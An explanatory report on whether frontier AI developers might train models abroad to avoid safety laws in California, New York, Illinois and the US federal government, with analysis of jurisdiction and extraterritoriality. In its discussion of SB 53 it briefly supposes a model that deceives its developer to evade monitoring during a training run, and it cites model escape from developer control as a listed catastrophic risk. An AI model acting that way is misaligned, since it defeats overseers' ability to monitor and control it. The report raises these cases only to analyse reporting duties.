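# Would AI developers train frontier models abroad to avoid domestic safety rules?

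## What training abroad means and when it would escape a safety rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI. Companies train these models in large data centres, and a shortage of grid power in the United States has led some of them to look for sites abroad. California, New York and the European Union have also adopted safety rules for the companies that train frontier models, known as frontier developers. This has raised the worry that a developer could train in a country with few rules to avoid the rules at home. Companies have encouraged this worry. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In a response to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI also described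 the choice of where to train as a strategic one.

### What a frontier training run is

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers it computes with, until it predicts the data well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, and running it to answer a request is called inference.

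Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations, which developers carry out on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the guide, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, $490 million and 246 million hours of computing on an H100, a common Nvidia chip. That is about a hundred days of continuous computing on 100,000 H100s. The estimates depend on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model.

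Developers use many times as much computing power on experiments and unreleased models as on the final training run, according to Ostrovsky, so a company that moved only that run abroad would leave most of its research computing where it was. A developer could also split the training itself, pretraining a model in one country, where it learns from bulk data, and refining it in later stages in another. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that progress no longer comes mainly from larger pretraining runs, which would weaken rules that track those runs.

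A training run needs chips, power, staff and data, some of which cross borders more easily than others. Developers can copy data, and staff can operate a distant cluster remotely. Power mostly stays where the plants and the grid are, so the chips have to go to it. The chips also have to be close together. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training a model of that name, identifies the binding constraint as the number of linked chips available in a single location, because capacity scattered across regions is no substitute. The same team still moved its work between its cloud providers' regions several times as capacity became available. Few countries can offer such a location. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference only, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A single location may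 also stop being enough. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest US power plant can generate, and that developers could respond by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable.

Nobody sits waiting for a training run to reply, which is why it can happen far from users. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) makes this point about data centres in the global south: training depends less on latency, the delay that a network adds, so closeness to the user is not a key consideration. Inference is different, though not uniformly so. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, write the condition for serving a request from a given site roughly as follows:

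delay to the service's front end + m × (delay between front end and chips) + queueing + computation ≤ the delay the task can tolerate

Distance lengthens the second term, which is multiplied by m, the number of trips a task makes between the front end and the chips. If each trip takes 0.15 seconds, a single question is barely delayed, but an AI agent that makes twenty trips loses three seconds. Long conversations also tie a user to the chips that already hold the earlier exchanges, because other chips would have to process them again. Overnight batch work has neither problem and can run almost anywhere the law allows. Luo and Yang tested this with a stylised simulation and no data from a working service, so their result supports the mechanism but not any estimate of how much traffic it affects. A developer with customers at home will tend to keep much of its inference, and with it a copy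 of the weights, near them even if training goes abroad.

### Regulatory arbitrage, and two questions about it

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to fall under lighter rules while the underlying business stays much the same. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, attributes it to the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, adopts the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between the laws of two places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences in how the law classes similar activities. Training abroad to avoid a rule would be jurisdictional arbitrage. Trimming a domestic training run to just under a legal threshold of computing power would be categorical arbitrage.

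Training abroad counts as avoiding a safety rule only if the developer does it for that purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and bring the firm some benefit over plain compliance. A company that builds in the Gulf because the utility there can connect it two years sooner is not doing this, even if oversight weakens as a result.

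Hence there are two separate questions. One is whether developers would move training abroad to escape safety rules, and the other is whether moving for electricity weakens oversight, whatever the motive. In the Gulf data centre example, the developer was not trying to avoid a rule, and its home state may still have every right to regulate it. However, international law separates the authority to make law for someone from the authority to compel compliance, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. The developer's duties still apply after the move, but compliance is harder to check because home-state inspectors cannot enter a building in another country without that country's consent.

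A developer's reason for training abroad affects which policies could keep it at home. A government might keep developers who would leave to escape its rules by loosening those rules or tying them to something that cannot be moved abroad. Loosening the rules will not bring back developers who left for electricity. A company may also have both motives, going abroad for electricity and then choosing the site with lighter rules from two with equally good supply.

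### Three departures and three kinds of rule

The rules a developer escapes by going abroad depend on what it moves or gives up. It may move only the chips, training in a foreign data centre while its headquarters, staff and customers stay. Pollman describes how Amazon similarly moved delivery-drone research to the Canadian border and the United Kingdom when US rules were restrictive and test permits slow. A developer may instead move the company to another state and keep serving the same users. After litigation in the Netherlands, the founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. A developer may also give up its home market. OpenAI briefly did this on a smaller scale in a foreign market when it cut off ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions, as *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) mentions. Finally, a developer can keep a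 single model off the market and use it only inside the company (internal deployment), which gives up much less than leaving a market altogether.

Safety rules differ in what triggers them. A site-based rule applies because of where training happens, a developer-based rule because of who trains the model, and a market-based rule because of where the model is sold or used. These triggers roughly match long-accepted grounds for making law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by US lawyers and scholars, lists conduct within a state's territory, the activities of its nationals abroad, and conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within its territory.

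The same duty can apply to different developers, depending on how a legislature writes the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists demands that governments could make of frontier developers: notifying the government before a frontier run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. A legislature could impose the duty to notify on anyone who trains within its borders, on any company with its headquarters there, or on anyone who sells a model there. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, but such a statute could still apply only to developers that do business in the state.

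The table below shows the effect of each departure, using one duty as an example of each kind of rule. Each row assumes that the developer changes nothing else.

| Departure | Site-based rule: report large data centres on home soil | Developer-based rule: companies with their seat at home notify the government before a run | Market-based rule: share safety tests before selling at home |
|---|---|---|---|
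| Moving only the chips | **Escapes.** The new data centre stands abroad, so the developer has nothing to report. | Still bound. The company must give notice of a run in the Gulf as it would of one in Texas. | Still bound. Home customers cannot buy the model until the developer shares its tests. |
| Moving the company | Still bound. The data centre at home has a foreign owner and the same duty to report. | **Escapes.** The company now has its seat elsewhere and owes no notice. | Still bound. The company sells at home as a foreign supplier and must share its tests. |
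| Giving up the home market | Still bound. The data centre is still on home soil. | Still bound. The company keeps its seat, so it must give notice even of a model it sells only abroad. | **Escapes.** Without a sale at home, no duty to share tests arises. |

Each way of leaving, by itself, escapes only one kind of rule. A developer facing all three kinds would have to leave in all three ways, and it would have to stop both training and selling in a state to escape a law that applies to anyone who does either there.

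Real law is less clear-cut than the table. If the chips are abroad and the engineers who run them are at home, where training happens is debatable. Google made a similar argument against an Illinois privacy law, claiming that its conduct took place in the cloud on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case and looked instead to the Illinois residents who had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois. If a company moves its seat only on paper, a rule may still apply because of where its parent or management is. A market-based law can also contain a duty that depends on the training site. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether that copyright law covers training outside the EU.

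### When a move would pay

A departure that escapes a rule is not yet worth making. Pollman draws the basic test from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer: such planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. For a training site, one can write it as

n × s > M + D + R

Here s is the rule's cost to the developer per run, n is the number of runs the site will host, M is the cost of moving, D is the cost of delay, and R is the revenue and goodwill the developer loses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives a figure of one or two frontier runs a year, so a site with a useful life of five years would host between five and ten.

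Both safety rules and building abroad can cause delay. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot waited roughly six months for a mandatory Chinese security assessment, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year, so a site abroad designed for today's largest run and finished a year late would have about half the power that a frontier run then needed. A developer that is going abroad for electricity anyway has already accepted M and D, so even a small saving on rules could decide which country it picks.

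R is the hardest term to estimate. Pollman argues that a company that openly games the rules can lose its "social license", the public's willingness to let it operate. Pollman's example is Uber, which lost its London licence in 2017 partly because of software it had used elsewhere to evade enforcement.

The host country must also be less burdensome overall. A developer can't choose a country's laws and other attractions separately, and a country without AI rules may still have weak courts, poor protection for trade secrets or a government that wants access to the data centre. Pollman gives this as one reason technology companies keep expanding in expensive and comparatively regulated places such as the San Francisco Bay Area.

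Finally, the home state has to let the resources the developer needs leave the country. It can control advanced chips, model weights, investment and skilled staff, and a government that licenses chip exports can attach licence conditions, which must be met for the licence to stay valid. Its control may also extend to foreign companies. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced a rule on overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

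### What each kind of evidence can establish

A law's text shows which trigger the legislature chose, and so which moves abroad would escape the rule. It doesn't show how a court would read an untested clause or whether any company has considered leaving. Export rules and licences show what a home state can demand of a data centre abroad, but governments rarely publish the licences, and a written condition doesn't prove that anyone checks compliance.

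Economic and legal arguments can show whether moving training abroad would make sense for a developer with given costs. They are weakest in their inputs, because developers seldom disclose what a rule or a month's delay costs them. A host state's statutes, budget and technical staff indicate what it could oversee, but not whether it would want to inspect a major investor.

Where developers build data centres is the most direct evidence of their behaviour. If they built many more sites abroad soon after a rule passed at home, that would be evidence that they were avoiding the rule. But many places that offer quick access to power also have light rules, so choosing one of them does not show which of the two attracted the developer. A data centre's location also does not show whether its owner uses it for training or inference.

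Companies' threats to leave are weak evidence of what they intend, because a threat is easy to make and may soften a bill. Their later conduct is better evidence, but if legislators weakened the bill first, it doesn't show what the company would have done under the original. Precedents from other industries can show that firms do move to escape rules, and under what conditions. How far they apply to AI depends on how similar the cases are. For example, a shipowner can change a vessel's flag without building a new ship, while an AI developer that moves training abroad may need new data centers.

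## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and none of them exempts a model because the developer trained it abroad. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, in an amended form that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose duties phase in during 2027 and 2028. A commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the laws' shared scope and definitions as one coherent compliance regime. The laws differ mainly in the connection to the state that each requires.

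### What triggers each law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer that pretrained a model in Abu Dhabi and refined it in California would have to count the compute used in both places. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

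These definitions do not mention location, so SB 53 is a developer-based rule without the usual condition that the developer be located in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California law as "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders" and contrasts it with New York's.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word and adds a clause limiting the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model trained in Abu Dhabi therefore still comes under the act if New Yorkers can use it or if engineers in a Manhattan office helped develop it.

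The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted) uses the same definitions as California's law and has no general scope clause. One duty does depend on location, because from January 2027 a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That fits New York's clause well, but the Californian and Illinois definitions are wider because they do not require even local users.

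| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Connection to the state | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None for most duties; the disclosure statement covers activity at least partly in Illinois |
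| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 also proposed that private organisations certify AI models under state supervision, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, contained a rule on where developers train their models.

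### A San Francisco developer trains in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a company headquartered in San Francisco with revenue above $500 million rents chips in Abu Dhabi and trains a model there with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. The company is then a large frontier developer under SB 53 and must meet every duty in the act.

The company must first write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including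 how the company protects unreleased model weights, such as the copy in Abu Dhabi, from theft by insiders or outsiders. But SB 53 lets developers decide the substance and sets no minimum, so the company could describe strict controls for its foreign site or write one general paragraph for all its sites.

The company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The duty applies when it makes the model available to any third party, so a release in Europe alone would be enough. The report includes the release date, the intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It need not name the training site, the data centre operator or the amount of computing used, so it could omit the fact that the model was trained in Abu Dhabi.

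The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If engineers use the new model to write code before its release, the summaries must include any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, wherever the engineers work.

The company must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would have to report an incident in which the model deceived it to get round monitoring during the Abu Dhabi run, if the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. Theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if an intruder copied the finished weights from the Abu Dhabi data centre,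 the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed. The same gap exists for a data centre in California, but local police and prosecutors there could at least investigate the break-in.

Whistleblower protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The company may not silence them by contract or retaliate when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and it must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Safety staff in San Francisco keep these rights when the chips are abroad. The Emirati data centre operator's technicians do not have them because they work for a different company, though they may be best placed to notice a security failure on site.

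Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, so one maximum penalty would equal about 0.2 percent of the cost of such a run. Compliance is also cheap, because the law mostly requires documents that, according to the legislature's findings, the major developers already produce voluntarily. The California Assembly's committee analysis describes the bill as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Training abroad to avoid the law would therefore save a developer little per run.

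SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect data centres in California or anywhere else, so moving chips abroad would not reduce their inspection powers under the act. It would, however, make physical evidence and potential witnesses harder to reach in a lawsuit. The first official reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027. The act requires these reports to give anonymised totals, which may not show whether any incident happened abroad.

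From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, which could bring an outsider closer to the Abu Dhabi site. It is the only one of the three states to do so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The company must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and the audit must assess the company's internal controls. The law gives the auditor no right to enter a building that someone else owns, but the company can write access into its contract with the data centre operator. A private auditor who enters under that contract is not exercising Illinois's authority on Emirati soil, though access would still depend on what the Emirati government allowed.

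### Changing one fact at a time

If a foreign subsidiary does the training, the law's application depends on which company counts as the frontier developer. SB 53 includes affiliates when calculating revenue but doesn't automatically extend one company's duties to another. The subsidiary is a large frontier developer because it trained the model and its parent's revenue counts toward its own. The parent may be one too, because the definition includes a person who "initiated" the training. A San Francisco parent that ordered the run, paid for it and supplied the code would find it hard to deny initiating it. A parent whose subsidiary ran its own research programme would have a stronger argument, and might then be able to release the model in California without being treated as having trained it. The parent could still become responsible by refining the model at home, depending on how a court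 read the rule that counts the computing used in earlier training together with that used in later changes. New York's scope clause avoids this problem because it depends on the model's presence in the state, but the law's duties still fall on whoever counts as the developer.

Under SB 53, a company that never releases a model does not have to publish a transparency report for it. The requirements for the framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports and whistleblower protection still apply, since none of them depends on a release. The result could be different in New York, where the RAISE Act does not apply to a model if nobody in the state helps to develop or operate it.

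Finally, a developer might have no office in California, but have its headquarters in Texas and sell to Californians over the internet. The definitions in SB 53 would still cover it. Any obstacle to applying the law would come from the limits courts place on a state's power over companies based elsewhere.

### How far a state can reach

California courts presume that a state statute does not govern events outside the state unless its language or purpose shows that the legislature meant it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime law to visiting employees who worked in California, but refused to extend the state's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked elsewhere for the same California company. A developer could use this presumption against parts of SB 53, most plausibly against whistleblower rights for staff who work permanently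 in Abu Dhabi. It helps less against the framework and reporting requirements, because a San Francisco company that fails to publish or send a required document commits the violation in San Francisco.

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a company can normally be sued on any matter in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. California courts therefore have jurisdiction over the San Francisco developer wherever it trains its models. In other states, the claim must arise from or relate to the company's dealings with the state. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed suits in the states where Ford's cars had crashed because Ford served those markets extensively, even though it had designed, built and first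 sold the cars elsewhere. Similarly, a Texan developer that sells a model to Californians probably could not avoid a suit in California over a missing transparency report by arguing that it trained the model elsewhere. The case for jurisdiction would be much weaker if the suit concerned the developer's internal use of a model that no Californian had used.

The foreign subsidiary is harder to sue. Courts generally treat parent and subsidiary as separate companies, so the parent's California address does not by itself give a court power over the Emirati company. Even if California won, it might struggle to collect, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce foreign penalties. It would then have to look for assets in the United States.

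The US Constitution also limits state laws through the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Opponents of state AI laws often argue that these laws govern conduct nationwide. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened this argument considerably. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very tight confinement, and most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers lost by five votes to four, with the justices divided over when courts should weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits.

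*Ross* supports state laws that make safety duties a condition of selling in the state, even if developers must change how they train elsewhere. But the pork law in that case applied to sales in California, and SB 53 has no such condition. Applied to the Texan company's unreleased model, SB 53 would regulate conduct with hardly any connection to California, which the Court did not approve in *Ross*. The Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which involved an Illinois takeover law that applied to transactions between people outside Illinois. New York's clause is narrower as written and easier to defend. If a court rejected one application of SB 53, the act's severability clause would preserve the rest.

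Training in Abu Dhabi, unlike training in Texas, also raises the objection that SB 53 interferes with US foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court held that the law interfered with the president's agreements with European governments over Holocaust-era claims. SB 53 is also partly a disclosure law about foreign conduct. But because the decision depended on the conflict with those agreements, it would threaten SB 53 only if one of the law's requirements conflicted with federal policy towards the host country, for example under an agreement about data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

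A company with no headquarters, staff or customers in California would thus be fairly safe from SB 53, whatever the law's definitions say. To reach that position, a Californian company would have to leave the state and stop serving customers there. Training its models abroad would not help. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together hold about 20 percent of the US population and 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois.

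### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can displace these laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress acted, the San Francisco developer could be freed from its state duties without moving its training, at a much lower cost than relocating.

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband programme. In July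 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so the question was not settled there.

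Federal pressure has worked against a state bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same 10^26 threshold as California's law. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

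In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that one clause would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits. All three state laws require disclosure and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires audits, so the clause's effect on them would depend largely on whether "new" includes laws already passed. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep any more protective law. She had not released the full text by the end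 of the month.

The industry still wants a single standard. At a panel in Washington on December 1, the head of the trade group CCIA warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was talking about leaving markets, not moving data centres. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the new Congress's AI legislation is still unclear.

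## Federal law and federal proposals

A San Francisco company that trains in Abu Dhabi has duties under California law but almost none under federal law. As of December 2026, no federal law written for AI safety requires a developer to announce a frontier training run, test the model, protect its weights or report an accident, whether the run takes place in Texas or Abu Dhabi. US lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirm that no single, comprehensive federal law governs AI development. A company therefore had no such federal safety rules to escape by moving its chips abroad in 2026.

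Some general laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including those in foreign commerce that involve material conduct in the United States or are likely to cause foreseeable injury there. The commission could act if the company published false claims from San Francisco about security at its Abu Dhabi site, but the law poses little risk to a company that makes no claims. The government can also use export controls, as it did in June 2026 when it directed the US developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

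### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

A federal reporting duty existed for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report current and planned training, physical and digital protections for the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, capacity and location.

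The order set thresholds that would apply until Commerce chose its own. For models, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters, it was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking. That is roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the precision common in training, which at their theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

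The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity for defence. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that a law for mobilising industry did not authorise ongoing reports on commercial software, but no court settled the question while the order was in force.

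The duty would have covered a US developer's training runs abroad. The order applied to "companies" and set no condition on where they trained. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have applied to US citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A San Francisco company would therefore have had to report a run in Abu Dhabi just as it would a run at home. A separately incorporated Emirati subsidiary fell outside the definition, so the company might have avoided reporting if the subsidiary had really conducted the run itself.

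BIS never finalized the rule. Commerce had begun collecting reports in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. An administration can therefore create a reporting duty that covers foreign training without a new statute, but the next administration can end it by revoking the order.

### Voluntary arrangements since then

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, after which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.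 After industry objected, officials cut this period from 90 days, according to Slaughter and May. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

The order covers models based on what they can do, regardless of where the company trained them. But the 30-day access period depends on a planned release, so there is no date from which to count it if a company keeps a model for internal deployment. The framework that agencies wrote under the order may contain terms on foreign sites, but the administration had not published it by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

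The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute announced the agreements but did not publish their text, so outsiders cannot check whether they include terms on where models are trained. Developers can give testers access over a network, so training abroad need not impede the tests. But CAISI learns little from testing a finished model about who could copy its weights at the data centre. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would establish CAISI by statute (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

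On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The commitments, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", with no reference to location. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so a company that kept its word would also monitor a training run in Abu Dhabi.

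Nobody can enforce that promise in court. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also provides for no government-appointed auditor or common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out large amounts of computing power, are not among the six signatories.

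### When a US statute applies abroad

If Congress imposes safety duties on AI developers, courts will have to decide whether those duties cover training in another country. US courts presume that a federal statute governs only conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption is a rule for interpreting statutes and does not limit Congress's power to regulate American companies abroad.

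The presumption that federal laws apply only within the United States can be hard to overcome. Ali Boureslan, a US citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company, sued under the federal law against employment discrimination. The law covered employers in "commerce", which it defined to include commerce between a state and any place outside it. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this language was not enough to make the law apply in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover US citizens working abroad. The amendment also created a presumption that an American employer is responsible for discrimination by a foreign company it controls.

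*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) made the presumption stricter. Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and sued in New York, claiming that a subsidiary in Florida had produced false figures. Lower courts had long asked whether enough of the conduct, or enough of its effects, occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that the securities law covered only trades on American exchanges and other purchases and sales in the country, so the investors' claim failed despite the alleged deception in Florida.

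*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the current two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad, which can come from context rather than an explicit statement. The Court found such an indication in the federal racketeering law because that law incorporates other crimes that plainly cover foreign conduct. Without one, the court identifies the statute's "focus", the conduct it seeks to regulate, and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States. Courts apply the test to each provision separately. In *RJR Nabisco*, the ban on racketeering reached some foreign conduct, but private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries suffered in the United States.

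For frontier training, the result would probably depend on the kind of duty. A duty to file a report concerns what the company does or fails to do at headquarters, so a court could enforce it against the San Francisco company as a domestic application of the law. A duty to protect a training cluster, or a ban on training, concerns conduct in Abu Dhabi and needs clearer wording. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that generic terms such as "any person" are not enough. The federal ban on making nuclear weapons explicitly applies to any person "inside or outside of the United States".

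### What the pending bills attach to

None of the bills had become law by December 2026. The main House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It would create federal versions of the states' frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and audits. Companies would also have to report any unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been harmed. The company would therefore have to report the theft in Abu Dhabi, which California's law does not require.

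Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department and give the assessor access to staff, records and systems. The assessor would have to disclose any material limit on that access, which would probably include an Emirati operator's refusal to let the assessor into the building.

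The bill's definitions don't depend on where training happens. A frontier developer is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started training one, and the model must be available or in use in such commerce. The San Francisco company easily meets these conditions, but the Supreme Court held in Boureslan's case that similar language about commerce did not extend a law abroad. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), mentions no clause on conduct outside the country. The reporting duties would probably still apply to a training run in Abu Dhabi, but rules on how the company trains there would be open to challenge.

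Daily penalties raise the cost of the uncertainty. Each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million, so a violation lasting through a hundred-day training run could cost $100 million, about a fifth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

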